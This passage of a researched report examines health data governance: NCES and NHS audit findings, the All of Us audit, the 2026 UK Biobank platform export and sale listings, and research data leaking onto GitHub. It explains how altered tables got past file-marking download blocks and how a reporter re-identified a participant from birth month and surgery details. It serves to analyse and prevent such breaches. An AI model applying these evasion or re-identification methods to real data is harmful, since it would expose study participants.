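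NCES's *Statistical Standards Program* still includes a section on the most common violations. An older version of that list had eleven entries. Four were formalities: a missing on-screen warning, a removed warning label, unlabelled copies, and a failure to tell the office about staff changes. A fifth, the lack of an automatic shutdown, was a minor security gap. The other six concerned control of the data. Researchers used the data from another location, let the data or a copy leave the licensed site, failed to return files, failed to destroy extracts at the end of the project, or lost control of the data in general.

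The list describes what happens to copies in ordinary offices, and more than half of the items on it could lead to exposure. dbGaP's self-reported violations include few cases of this sort and none in which a user forgot to delete an extract, perhaps because a user who forgets does not know there is anything to report.

However, the list gives no numbers, so it cannot be used to calculate a violation rate. NCES does not say in its notice to applicants whether it picks sites at random or by risk. That choice would matter little if NCES inspects most licence holders, but "likely" does not show how many it inspects.

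The formal penalties are much heavier than in England. A site that breaks the rules without disclosing anything receives a written warning and has 20 working days to explain how it has fixed the problem. NCES can also revoke the licence. Unlawful disclosure is a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. In March 2025, the American Educational Research Association warned that NCES might cancel access to the restricted data within days (AERA, 2025). The IES website still listed restricted-use datasets in April 2026.

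### Audit rates and self-reported rates

NIH counted roughly one violation for every 1,100 approved requests. NHS Digital's auditors found a breach at every organisation they examined in one year. Dividing one rate by the other would not give a meaningful estimate of the share of violations that users report.

The two rates have different units. An organisation under audit has to meet dozens of requirements, and one failure is enough to put it in breach. Suppose there are 50 requirements, and an organisation has a 10% chance of missing each, independently of the rest. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, and the chance that all 33 organisations miss at least one is about 84%. A clean sweep of breaches is therefore what one would expect even if organisations met nine requirements out of ten. (The 50 and the 10% are invented, and real failures tend to cluster in badly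 run organisations.)

Audits and incident reports also differ in what they count as a problem. If GSK had held dbGaP data and reported its own incidents, it would probably have told NIH about the analysts in North America, provided it had noticed them, but it would have been much less likely to report the overdue training or the incomplete register. Even the untested cloud storage, which was a real danger, might have gone unreported, because it was a standing condition and incident reports are designed for events. An auditor who finds a weakness that has existed for two years counts it once, but the same weakness may never appear in self-reported incidents.

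The data users also differ. NHS Digital audited drug companies and NHS commissioners as well as universities, and a commissioner handling identifiable records has more ways to fail than a geneticist with a coded file. NHS Digital also states in its reports that its auditors looked only at a sample of each recipient's activities and may have missed other nonconformities. In remote audits, they could not see some of the physical controls.

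A self-reporting rate can be calculated only by comparing reported and audited breaches within the same group of users. A custodian could audit recipients at random and check how many of the breaches it found had already been reported. If auditors found 200 reportable breaches and users had already reported 20 of them, the self-reporting rate would be 10%. Neither the BMJ's figures nor NIH's include the number of breaches that were both reported by users and found by auditors.

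The audits still give reason to doubt that NIH's 0.1% is the share of users who break the rules. They show that ordinary, reputable organisations routinely break data agreements, and that some of these violations leave data poorly protected. GAO suspected that NIH was missing violations of its security requirements, and an audit of NIH's users might have found ones such as unencrypted transfers and unfixed weaknesses. There is much less evidence that data actually got out, since most of the cases described above, apart from Virgin Care, involved only a risk of exposure.

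### Audits of controlled environments

Most of these findings concern organisations that hold their own copy of the data. If GSK had worked inside a TRE, many of its failures would have been impossible or somebody else's responsibility. It would have had no files to send unencrypted between sites and no cloud storage of its own to test.

NHS bodies have also audited a few users of their own controlled environment. In September 2022 NHS Digital audited a University College London study of COVID-19 and heart disease that used linked records from across England. The auditors found one nonconformity. The agreement required the named researcher to be a substantive employee of the university, but the researcher was not. They rated the risk as low. This was mostly a paperwork failure, although employment matters because it lets the university discipline a researcher who misuses the data.

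In June 2025 NHS England audited Evidera, a research company analysing COVID-19 records for the drug company AstraZeneca. It gave a low rating and recorded one agreement nonconformity, because Evidera's staff had used the secure environment and asked for outputs after their contract expired on 31 March.

NHS England recorded the Evidera finding as a failure by the recipient, but NHS England also ran the environment, and its system had let staff in without a valid contract. This was therefore a security failure by the custodian as well as a rule violation by the user. The staff were known and had been approved earlier, so the danger was probably small. The same gap would matter much more if it let in someone who had left the company.

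These audits are weak evidence that controlled environments are safer. The two audits of users in controlled environments made one finding each, against ten at GSK, but both were "focused", with a narrower scope than the GSK audit. The Evidera audit excluded the company's broader access controls. Neither audit covered the transfer or destruction of data, which is reasonable because the users were not meant to hold any. But in these environments the custodian, rather than the user, patches servers, keeps logs and blocks downloads, so the custodian has to be audited as well to test that work.

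HHS OIG audited All of Us, the NIH programme whose platform let auditors start a forbidden download by ticking a box. The audit came out in September 2025, and FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026) discussed it the following January. OIG chose a single programme, whose genetic data the health department regarded as a national security concern, and did not sample users or platforms, so its findings cannot be generalised to other research platforms.

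The auditors worked from November 2023 to June 2025 and visited the data centre in March 2024. They read its policies, interviewed officials, and tested selected controls themselves. They found several controls in place, including staff training, vulnerability scans, incident response and system monitoring. One failure involved staff who logged in from abroad without approval. A message warned them that they would lose access unless they produced the approval within 24 hours, but they could keep working in the meantime, which gave them enough time to copy a file.

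Other findings concerned administrative failures that had practical effects. The department's security office wanted systems with genetic data classed as high risk. NIH officials knew this but had not told the data centre, which classed its system as moderate risk and so did not adopt every control that a high-risk system needs. The centre's security plan also allowed 30 days to repair a critical weakness and 60 days to repair a high-risk one, twice as long as its agreement with NIH permitted, which would have given an attacker who learned of such a weakness more time to use it.

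HHS OIG has since closed all five of its recommendations, but on downloads it had asked only for "a control or compensating control", so NIH could satisfy that recommendation without blocking downloads outright. NIH had already told the auditors that it preferred its existing arrangement, though it promised to review that arrangement. A determined user may therefore still be able to take records out.

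The auditors also did not check whether any user had already done so. That would have required a search of past exports or evidence that the data had appeared elsewhere.

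## The 2026 export of UK Biobank data from its secure platform

In April 2026, sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace for private sellers, advertised the records of UK Biobank participants. UK Biobank had spent nearly two years moving researchers from downloading data under licence to analysing it in a controlled environment, and it believes the records came from that environment. Its board formed an Oversight Committee to investigate, and UK Biobank (2026) published the Committee's report on 4 June. Few custodians have described a failure of their own platform in such detail.

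### How participants' records could leave the platform

UK Biobank began in 2012 as a licensed-download regime. Researchers' institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract to keep the de-identified files secure and delete them when the project ended. Whole genome sequences were too large to send out, so UK Biobank commissioned a cloud service, the Research Analysis Platform, and opened it to all researchers in September 2021. The sequences have never been downloadable, but researchers could still download most other data, including clinic measurements, questionnaires and hospital diagnoses.

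In May 2024 UK Biobank decided on a "platform by default" policy. New projects would receive all their data on the platform, and existing projects would get no further downloads, with a few exceptions. By the end of August, UK Biobank and its contractor, the US company DNAnexus, had changed the download permissions in thousands of existing project workspaces. About 3,000 projects kept the copies they had already downloaded.

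The new block worked file by file. UK Biobank marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable, and the platform would not release a marked file. But researchers need to take away tables and statistics to publish in journals, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. A researcher could open a marked table with one row per participant, delete a column, rename another and save the table under a new name. The new table would still have a row for every participant, but the platform would treat it as the researcher's own work and let them download it as "results".

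Marking every file made from a marked file would not have helped, because genuine results come from marked files too. An average blood pressure and a list of half a million blood pressures can come from the same file, so a person or a program has to inspect the contents of each file before it leaves the platform. UK Biobank had no such check. It had a rule against presenting participants' records as results, compulsory training, and monitoring by DNAnexus, which reported unusual downloads only after they had happened.

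Monitoring of that kind works better for genomes than for tables. A table with 100 short codes for each of 500,000 participants has 50 million entries and might take up 200 megabytes. A legitimate file of genetic results, with one line for each of several million variants, can be larger. An export of diagnosis codes might therefore not stand out the way an export of raw sequences would. The Committee mentions earlier alerts about suspicious activity but none about the exports that ended up on Xianyu.

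UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until it had one. It wrote on its website that the check would let it obtain certification from the Department of Health and the NHS, which it wanted partly so that it could keep supplying the health records it already had. UK Biobank's first notice to software suppliers, *Airlock Software for Research Analysis Platform* (2025), came out on 23 April 2025, exactly a year before the platform closed. Bidding for the software that would inspect the files opened in February 2026 with UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026).

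The delay arose because UK Biobank estimated that checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and chose to develop an automated system instead. That was a fair reason to automate, but a weak one for leaving exports unchecked in the meantime. UK Biobank had accepted that GP records were too sensitive for a platform without an output check, yet the same people's hospital diagnoses were already on the platform. NHS England could insist on the check for GP records because it had not yet handed them over.

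### What the sellers offered

UK Biobank's staff examined more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Some also mentioned other collections, including All of Us. Three listings appeared to offer participants' records. UK Biobank gives participants different codes in different projects, so its analysts could compare the codes in a seller's sample with their own files to work out which project had received them.

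The listing reported in the original tip-off offered tables covering all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots that matched a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that an unregistered postgraduate had admitted exporting the data with a registered colleague's login and advertising them. It remains unclear whether the colleague lent the login willingly. The hospital told the postgraduate to delete everything. The screenshots showed only some of the records and fields, so the figure of 500,000 comes from the seller's description.

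The listing linked to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital is much harder to explain. It offered computer code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of a table. The participant codes in the screenshot belonged to a project that Chao-Yang ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital. Chao-Yang's investigator contacted the seller, reviewed the dataset being offered and reported that it was not the one UK Biobank had supplied to the project. UK Biobank analysed a copy and agreed. It had supplied that dataset to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital and three partner institutions.

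The screenshot therefore came from one project and the dataset from another. The seller may have had data from both, or may have got the screenshot from someone else. Nobody has said who exported the data or whose login they used. According to the report's summary, UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered participants' records on the platform and then exported them, but the detailed account does not establish that for this listing.

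A third advertisement was too vague for UK Biobank to tell what was for sale, so it asked an internet-monitoring company to obtain a sample. The sample was a table that included a few health outcomes, and UK Biobank traced it to a project at Tongji Hospital. The investigator there said that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had entered the platform through a registered researcher's account, exported the data and listed them for sale. The hospital inspected the employee's storage devices and reported finding no other UK Biobank data. This is the best supported of the three cases because UK Biobank had records from the seller as well as the hospital's explanation.

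After the story broke, another anonymous informant reported MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank could not conclusively match the informant's sample to a project, but traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University. UK Biobank asked the university to have the material removed and to explain its relationship with the company.

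UK Biobank and Alibaba believe that nobody bought data through the three listings, but Alibaba may not see a private sale arranged elsewhere. Xianyu's website cannot deliver data, so sellers send files by other means, such as a cloud drive. At least two sellers did hand data to people who were investigating them. The incident was an exposure on the ladder of failure whether or not anyone paid, since the sellers had no right to the records. There is no known case of re-identification from it.

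### From the tip-off to the closure

The platform stayed open for nine days after the first warning.

| April 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 14 | An anonymous researcher emails UK Biobank about a listing. Staff form a response team within two hours. |
| Wednesday 15 | Staff confirm that the listings are genuine. The chief executive learns of them at 3.40 pm. |
| Friday 17 | UK Biobank has by now written to three Chinese institutions. It also notifies the data protection regulator, the ICO. |
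| Monday 20 | UK Biobank tells the government, which asks Alibaba to remove the listings. |
| Tuesday 21 | The listings are gone, though new ones appear and Alibaba removes those too. The full board learns of the incident at about noon. |
| Wednesday 22 | Ministers meet UK Biobank's chair and chief executive. |
| Thursday 23 | UK Biobank starts to shut down the platform at 10.45 am. A minister tells the House of Commons at about midday, and UK Biobank emails 28,582 researchers at 12.15 pm. |

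In the first week UK Biobank worked mainly on removing the listings and tracing their sources. This did not prevent further exports, and until 23 April anyone else with a borrowed login could have used the same route. The Committee found that executives had been too slow to tell the board and that UK Biobank had taken too long to contact participants, but it did not criticise the nine days themselves. UK Biobank emailed participants between 28 April and 1 May and sent letters between 1 and 7 May, so many first heard the news from the media. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw.

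An independent risk expert who advised the Committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the tip-off. It already paid a company to watch the internet and the dark web, but none of its monitoring had found any of the listings that mentioned UK Biobank. It had built the platform partly to see what researchers did with the data, yet it learned of this breach from an outsider, as NIH had with many of its own.

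### Corrections to the first reports

Murray (2026), a technology minister, gave the public its first official account in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*. He told MPs that UK Biobank had revoked the access of the research institutions "identified as the source of the information". He called the incident an abuse of the charity's data and stressed that the investigation was continuing. He did not mention borrowed accounts, and a listener could easily have concluded that approved researchers had downloaded the data legitimately and then tried to sell it.

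Six weeks later the Committee reported that the exporters at two hospitals had no right to use the platform. This correction changes which safeguards would help. Better vetting and the threat of a ban might deter a registered researcher who is tempted to sell data, but they do much less to stop a temporary employee unknown to UK Biobank. To stop someone like that, the platform needs to check that the person using an account is its holder, and account holders need a reason to guard their logins.

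The list of institutions changed too. When the science minister, Lord Vallance, repeated the statement in the House of Lords on 28 April, he named Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union. The last two came from the listing whose dataset turned out to belong to a project in Shanghai. He did not name Tongji, which has the clearest link to a file that a seller actually supplied.

Some news coverage gave the impression that DNA was on sale. tportal's *Zdravstveni podaci pola milijuna Britanaca ponuđeni na prodaju na kineskoj Alibabi*, a Croatian report that drew on the Guardian, had a subheading about genome sequences, brain scans and blood samples. The text below it lists these as things UK Biobank holds, not things anyone was selling. The Committee found only tabular data in the listings, but that finding covers what sellers offered, not everything that could have left the platform.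 UK Biobank protected the genome sequences with the same kind of file marking as the diagnoses, so a researcher could presumably have copied a selection of genetic variants into a new table and downloaded it.

tportal also reported that no technical barrier prevented downloads. In fact there was a barrier, but it stopped only the files that UK Biobank had supplied, in their original form. Other outlets wrote of hacking, and SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* still has an "April attack". In the two cases that the hospitals explained, the exporters logged in with working credentials and used a download function that the platform offered to everyone.

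### Gaps in the evidence

The Committee warned that its description relied heavily on what the institutions and their investigators said, which UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify. It did not know who the sellers were or why they acted. A hospital that faces a ban has a motive to blame a student or a temporary worker, because a rogue individual is less damaging than a research group that passes data around. The two explanations may still be true. The postgraduate is said to have confessed, though UK Biobank learned of the confession through the investigator.

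Even the claim that the data came from the platform depends partly on these statements. The Second Xiangya project had run for several years and held an older downloaded copy. UK Biobank's analysts could match a screenshot to the project by its participant codes, but that match would not by itself show whether the seller took the table from the platform or from a hospital computer. If it came from a hospital computer, the failure was in licensed download, not in the controlled environment. The investigator's account supports the platform as the source, and UK Biobank accepts it.

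DNAnexus has given UK Biobank archived logs going back to mid-2024 that could settle the question, and UK Biobank was still working through them in June. The Committee cautioned that the logs might be incomplete. The logs also record accounts rather than people, so an export by the postgraduate would appear under the colleague's name. The generic logins at GSK's contractor caused the same problem, though here an investigator would at least know whom to question.

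The Committee does not give the dates of the exports, which would also help show whether the account holders were involved. According to UK Biobank's *Enable Two-Factor Authentication on UKB-RAP by Monday 23rd June* (2025), researchers have needed both a password and a code from an authenticator app to log in since 23 June 2025. The code changes every 30 seconds, so if the exports happened after that date, the account holders probably helped, by reading out a code or leaving a session open. If they happened earlier, anyone with the password could have logged in.

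The members of the Oversight Committee, which wrote the report, all held posts on UK Biobank's board or its committees, and one of them chaired the committee that approves access. The Committee's secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who was also one of the executives it interviewed. The geneticist Ewan Birney still called the report independent in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, but these ties are a reason to treat its reassurances with more caution than its admissions. UK Biobank had little to gain from inventing a missing output check or a late message to participants, but it had an obvious interest in describing the incident as "contained rapidly".

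### How each of the five controls performed

UK Biobank had most of the Five Safes in some form, and the incident tested them very unevenly.

| Control | What UK Biobank had | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | A committee reviewed every application, and institutions reported annually | Present, but it could not stop someone outside the project |
| Safe people | Background and sanctions checks on researchers, and compulsory training | Failed at two hospitals, where unvetted people used vetted people's accounts |
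| Safe settings | A cloud platform that blocked downloads of supplied files | Failed, because altered copies could leave |
| Safe data | De-identified records with some details removed or coarsened | Worked as intended, and limited the damage |
| Safe outputs | Review of publications | No check on files before they left the platform |

The data control gave participants some protection, because a buyer would not have received their names. UK Biobank also withholds exact dates of birth, rare occupations and free-text notes, and it blurs faces in brain scans. When a project needs locations, it normally supplies a one-kilometre square, or a ten-kilometre square in sparsely populated areas. The records were still detailed enough to be worth stealing, and the Committee asked for new research on how easily someone could re-identify participants, a question that a Guardian test had already raised.

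Because the codes differ from project to project, they also let analysts trace a few lines in a screenshot to one project among thousands. The codes were not meant to stop an export. A custodian can trace a licensed download the same way, provided the thief leaves the codes in.

UK Biobank had already removed or coarsened some details that a facility with strong output checks might have left in, because it had prepared the data for download. Moving the same data onto a platform therefore added protection, even with the gap. Before 2024, a researcher could download a supplied table without altering it or breaking any rule. The incident is good evidence that the platform fell well short of its purpose, but not that UK Biobank's participants would have been safer under the old arrangement.

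### Whether the platform was a trusted research environment

People who run TREs could argue that this case is not evidence against TREs, because a platform that lets files leave unchecked is not a true TRE. Andrew Morris, the director of Health Data Research UK, the national institute for health data science, called output checking "a critical safeguard" in the Science Media Centre's collection. NHS England had not accredited the platform as a secure data environment. UK Biobank expected the platform to be ready for assessment by the end of 2027, once the automated output check was in place.

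An argument like this becomes circular if any environment that loses data no longer counts as a TRE, because TREs would then have a perfect record by definition. The fair way to avoid this is to set the criteria before anything goes wrong, and critics had done so in this case. medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), written in March, noted that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody had independently assessed it against the Five Safes. Someone compiling a record of TREs with output checks could therefore have excluded UK Biobank before the outcome was known.

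But UK Biobank said publicly that it followed the Five Safes. An annex to the report states that it "adopts the Five Safes framework" and gives its own reading of each part. Safe settings meant that researchers received data under a contract with strict security requirements. Safe outputs meant that UK Biobank reviewed researchers' publications. These definitions date from when researchers downloaded the data and a custodian could do little else. Under them, UK Biobank could claim all five controls without ever inspecting an exported file. Participants and funders who relied on the description would have had no reason to suspect that exports might not be checked.

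The defence is therefore only partly right. Because there was no checker, we can learn little from the case about how often exports get past a trained one. But we can learn a good deal about how far to trust an environment's own description of its controls, and any estimate of the safety of "secure platforms" as a class has to include the case.

Borrowed logins would also be a problem in an environment with output checks, because someone with a colleague's account could read the records and photograph the screen. The checks would still greatly limit how much they could take. At 50 rows to a screen, copying a table of 500,000 participants would take 10,000 photographs, while downloading it would take minutes.

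The Committee wrote that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once a manual or automatic check is in place. That is probably right for an export as crude as the sellers' screenshots suggest, since any checker should notice a table with a row for each participant. But a check could miss data that a user has taken more trouble to hide. The Committee itself pointed out that someone might prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. Researchers may want to export such a model as a legitimate result, and a checker cannot tell what it has memorised by reading the file.

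### Recommendations, sanctions and the regulator

The board accepted all nine of the Committee's recommendations. Two say that the board should hear of any incident within 24 hours and that UK Biobank should be able to contact all participants on the same day. Three call for stronger security through an outside review of its systems, an internal team to look for misuse and leaked data, and a block on exports of participants' records. One calls for a full review of access procedures, including tougher sanctions, and another for the deletion of old downloads, with audits of the riskiest ones. The remaining two cover the research on re-identification and a review of how much risk the board will accept.

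None of the nine mentions shared accounts, although the reviews of access and monitoring could cover them. The omission is surprising because borrowed logins are the only explanation that any hospital has given. Louise Thomas, who studies medical imaging at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that she was shocked by the use of legitimate researchers' credentials, and asked what legal action would follow.

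Luc Rocher thought that UK Biobank should follow platforms such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data, a form of remote execution. This would remove the easiest way to export data, because a person with a borrowed login would have no table of participants to open and save, though somebody would still have to check the results. Thomas, by contrast, said that the platform could not support work in her field, which develops new ways of measuring organs from scans. Researchers there need to work directly with the images, on models that can take months to run.

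UK Biobank has banned Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, China-Japan Union and Tongji from its data. It may reconsider the bans on Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union when it finishes its investigation. It is also closing other approved projects at Second Xiangya and Tongji. The Second Xiangya investigator has confirmed deleting the project's older copy, but UK Biobank has to take such confirmations largely on trust, as NHS Digital did with its recipients. Each ban applies to every researcher at the hospital, most of whom had nothing to do with the sale. The bans may still be useful if they make hospitals monitor their accounts.

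The ICO had two enquiries open when the report came out. One concerned UK Biobank's handling of the data. In the other, the ICO's criminal investigators were examining whether a third party committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the consent of the body responsible for them. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in England, was also investigating. Alongside the report, the government published new guidance, *Safeguarding UK Human Genomic Data*. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance also centres on the Five Safes, so its effect will depend on whether custodians have to show that each control works.

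### The delayed reopening

On the day of the closure, UK Biobank told researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. It later moved the date to September. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) set out a staged plan and a six-month extension for every project. At first, researchers could work on the platform but not download anything. Later in the year, UK Biobank would introduce manual output checks with limited capacity, and by early 2027 it hoped to have an automated system that would let researchers export all their results. The more detailed schedule in the Committee's report has the system finished between April and June 2027.

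According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, reopening also requires an assurance from outside experts that the platform is secure, and approval from the government bodies that supply health records. Researchers and institutions must show that they have completed their training and annual reports and have deleted the data from finished projects. UK Biobank is also adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources, which should make it harder to bring in software that disguises data or smuggles it out. SC Media reports that the platform will log users out after 15 minutes of inactivity, and that some researchers remain barred because they have not removed participants' data from private code repositories. It also lists two-factor login among the new measures, although researchers had needed it since 2025.

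The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent cybersecurity company had confirmed the platform's security, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control the health data.

The long closure has also disrupted research. UK Biobank ended analyses that were running on 23 April, and researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines and funded projects. In August it was accepting no new applications, and UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next data release in the first half of 2027. These delays are one consequence of adding an output check after a breach instead of before one. If UK Biobank had hired even a small team of checkers in 2024, researchers would have waited longer for their results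 but might have kept access to the data.

The latest sign of progress is a University of Manchester notice of 26 November, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026). The university invited its researchers to hear from a UK Biobank training officer on 16 December about the dataset's "staged reopening" and what they may take off the platform. It gave no date on which researchers could log in.

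## Research data found on public code repositories

UK Biobank data also became public by accident, when researchers published participants' records alongside their analysis code on websites open to anyone. Outsiders, mainly a newspaper and one academic, supplied much of the public evidence about how often this happened.

### How participants' records travel with code

Scientific journals encourage researchers to publish their code so that others can check the analysis, and some require it. Many researchers use GitHub, where each project has its own folder, called a repository. Analysis code need not contain any data, but researchers often keep it in the same folder as the tables it reads, and those who upload the whole folder publish both.

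A less obvious way to disclose data is to upload a notebook, a document that stores code together with its results. An analyst who wants to check that a table has loaded properly may display its first five rows, and the notebook saves them. If she later uploads the notebook without the table, those five participants' records still go online.

Deleting a data file from a public GitHub repository may not remove it, because Git, the software on which GitHub runs, keeps earlier versions of a project. Anyone who opens a version from before the deletion can still see the file.

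UK Biobank first detected participants' records in an online repository in 2022, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). UK Biobank says the problem grew during 2025, as journals encouraged more researchers to share code. By then it had ended most downloads, so the records that appeared in 2025 must have come from older copies, the few projects still allowed to download data, or the platform itself.

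### Rocher's count of takedown notices

UK Biobank can have a file removed from GitHub by sending a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. GitHub publishes these notices, so Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, was able to collect the ones from UK Biobank. Rocher announced the results under the username Cynddl in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, a post on the discussion site Hacker News. It appeared on 23 April 2026, the day the government disclosed the Xianyu listings. By then, UK Biobank had sent 110 notices about 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers.

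These numbers don't show how many distinct datasets were uploaded, because two developers may have uploaded the same table and one repository may contain ten different tables. They also don't show how many participants the files covered.

The share of researchers who leaked data can't be reliably estimated by dividing the 170 developers by the 22,000 researchers who have used UK Biobank, which gives 0.8%. Rocher thinks that UK Biobank sends notices only as a last resort, for GitHub users it cannot identify and who probably never had approved access. If so, few of the 170 are among the 22,000. When UK Biobank recognises a developer as a registered researcher, it can ask them to take the file down without sending a notice, so the tracker would miss the most ordinary kind of accident. The tracker also leaves out files that UK Biobank never found and files on other sites, such as Zenodo and the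 Chinese site Gitee.

If Rocher is right about who receives the notices, people without approval held participants' data, either because a colleague passed it on or because they copied it from someone else's public repository. That would be a more serious failure than carelessly uploading a folder. Some recipients may still be approved researchers whose usernames do not identify them.

The count could also be too high, because some of the files may not contain data on individual participants. UK Biobank's notices often name particular files instead of whole repositories. About a quarter of the files are genetic, and some of these may hold only summary results. Another large share are tables, which Cynddl says only "could contain" participants' characteristics or health records. The 197 repositories are best read as places where UK Biobank believed its data had been exposed. They are probably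 a minority of all such places, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

Rocher and Morley's BMJ editorial cited the Guardian's March finding of at least 80 notices. The rise to 110 by 23 April might mean that researchers were uploading more data, that UK Biobank was searching harder after the bad publicity, or that the Guardian's count was incomplete.

A successful notice does not always end the exposure. Rocher knew of about 30 repositories, around 15% of the 197, that UK Biobank had asked GitHub to delete but that were still available elsewhere online, and he may not have found every copy. UK Biobank already knew about the site hosting them, having previously persuaded it to remove other data. Another user in the discussion claimed to have found a further repository with UK Biobank data in five minutes, and Rocher accepted the example. This anecdote suggests that finding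 the data took no special skill.

### The Guardian's re-identification test

On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had exposed UK Biobank data online on dozens of occasions. One dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. A UK Biobank volunteer agreed to let the newspaper try to find them in the data, and gave a reporter some personal health information. The reporter used the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation to identify their hospital diagnoses, according to Digital Health.

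A rough calculation shows why two facts can be enough to identify someone. The birth dates of UK Biobank's participants span about 35 years, or 420 months, so a file on 400,000 people has around 950 for each month of birth. If the type and year of an operation fit one participant in 10,000, the chance that none of the other 949 born in the same month shares them is (1 − 0.0001)^949, or 91%. UK Biobank withholds exact dates of birth, but in this example the month and year identify a participant almost as well.

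The calculation assumes that the searcher knows the person took part in UK Biobank. Without that knowledge, the insurer's reply from the first section is somewhat more convincing. If the file covers one in 50 people of the right age, about 47,500 people in the country were born in that month, and around five of them would have had such an operation. A single match in the file would be the right person only about one time in five. The Guardian's reporter knew that the volunteer was a participant. A relative or colleague might also know this about someone, and some participants mention the study on social media. More facts, such as a second operation, would also reduce the number of possible matches.

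UK Biobank's reply relied on the volunteer's consent. Collins had told participants in March that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". In June UK Biobank said more precisely that it knew of no case in which a researcher or anyone else had re-identified a participant without that person's active cooperation. It expressed this as a rate of less than one in 500,000 over 14 years. It accepted that a motivated person could re-identify someone by combining its data with public information, though "not easily".

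The volunteer's cooperation matters less than this reply suggests. It made the test ethical and gave the reporter accurate facts to search with. But friends, employers and former spouses often know a patient's birthday and that the patient had a major operation, and they could search a public file without the patient's permission. The test would have been much less informative if the volunteer had supplied something obscure, such as a list of blood test results.

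On the other side, the Guardian reported one successful match. One match cannot show what share of participants a stranger could find, and major surgery may be more distinctive than most people's medical histories. UK Biobank's rate has a weakness of its own because, like NIH's statement about harm to participants, it covers only cases that came to the custodian's attention. (A later section returns to unseen cases.)

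Rocher and Morley objected to UK Biobank's emphasis on the data being "de-identified", a label that British law does not use to decide how much protection data need. They thought the Guardian's match showed that the label is not enough. They also objected to UK Biobank's tone. In their view, custodians should investigate incidents to learn from them, as the NHS does with patient safety, and should tell participants when something goes wrong.

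Their practical argument was that people who lose trust withdraw their data. They pointed to care.data, a planned central database of English GP records, which collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out of having their data used beyond their own care. In 2021 the government had to delay a successor scheme after a similar backlash.

UK Biobank's experience has been milder so far. By 22 May, it had confirmed 158 withdrawals after the Xianyu listings. It reports that earlier stories about its data led to 31 withdrawals when the story concerned insurance companies and 166 when it concerned researchers in China. UK Biobank's participants volunteered for research and may be more forgiving than patients whose records the state proposed to collect by default. The greater danger may be to future studies, which have to persuade people to join.

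### The stock of old copies

The Oversight Committee that investigated the Xianyu listings also looked at accidental uploads. It blamed them mainly on the copies that UK Biobank had distributed under licensed download. UK Biobank lists four groups of institutions that have, or may have, such copies:

| Group | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Allowed to download data before August 2024 | About 1,500 |
| Agreement has expired, but the institution has not confirmed deletion | About 700 |
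| Exempt from the 2024 restriction on downloads | About 200 |
| May have taken participants' records off the platform despite the ban | No figure |

The report does not make clear how these groups overlap. Some or all of the 700 may be among the 1,500, and a large university with several projects could belong to several groups. The first three groups together could therefore contain anywhere from 1,500 to 2,400 different institutions.

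The Committee also gives figures for projects. Between 2012 and mid-2024, UK Biobank supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. About 3,000 of them still held data when the policy changed, and about 1,200 had yet to finish in April 2026. The last should end by April 2027. About 1,800 projects therefore reached the end of their contracts, but the figures do not show that UK Biobank verified 1,800 deletions. Several institutions can share one project, each under its own contract, so the project figures cannot be converted into numbers of institutions. Neither set of figures includes a count of the copies of the data, and tens of thousands of researchers had worked on these projects.

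UK Biobank had no confirmation of deletion from 700 institutions, which is a serious failure of oversight, but the number of surviving copies could be higher or lower than 700. Some of those institutions may have deleted the data years ago and ignored the reminders, while some that did confirm deletion may have overlooked an old laptop or a backup.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords on 28 April that these leftover downloads were the "most vulnerable" data. According to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), he said that UK Biobank was contacting all the institutions again and would grant no further access until they proved they had deleted the data. Collins repeated the condition in July but wrote of "confirming" deletion, a weaker standard than proof.

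Withholding access puts pressure on institutions that still want to use UK Biobank, but it has little effect on a university whose only interested researcher has retired. SC Media reported Collins as saying that most researchers had complied with the deletion requirements by November, but its brief does not give the number of institutions that had not. One commenter in the Science Media Centre's collection warned that an audit of downloads could do nothing about data already leaked online, for which it was "too late already".

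Some researchers had a good reason to keep their copies. When UK Biobank moved to its platform, scientists who analyse body scans objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank created the exemptions in response, and most of them run to the end of 2026.

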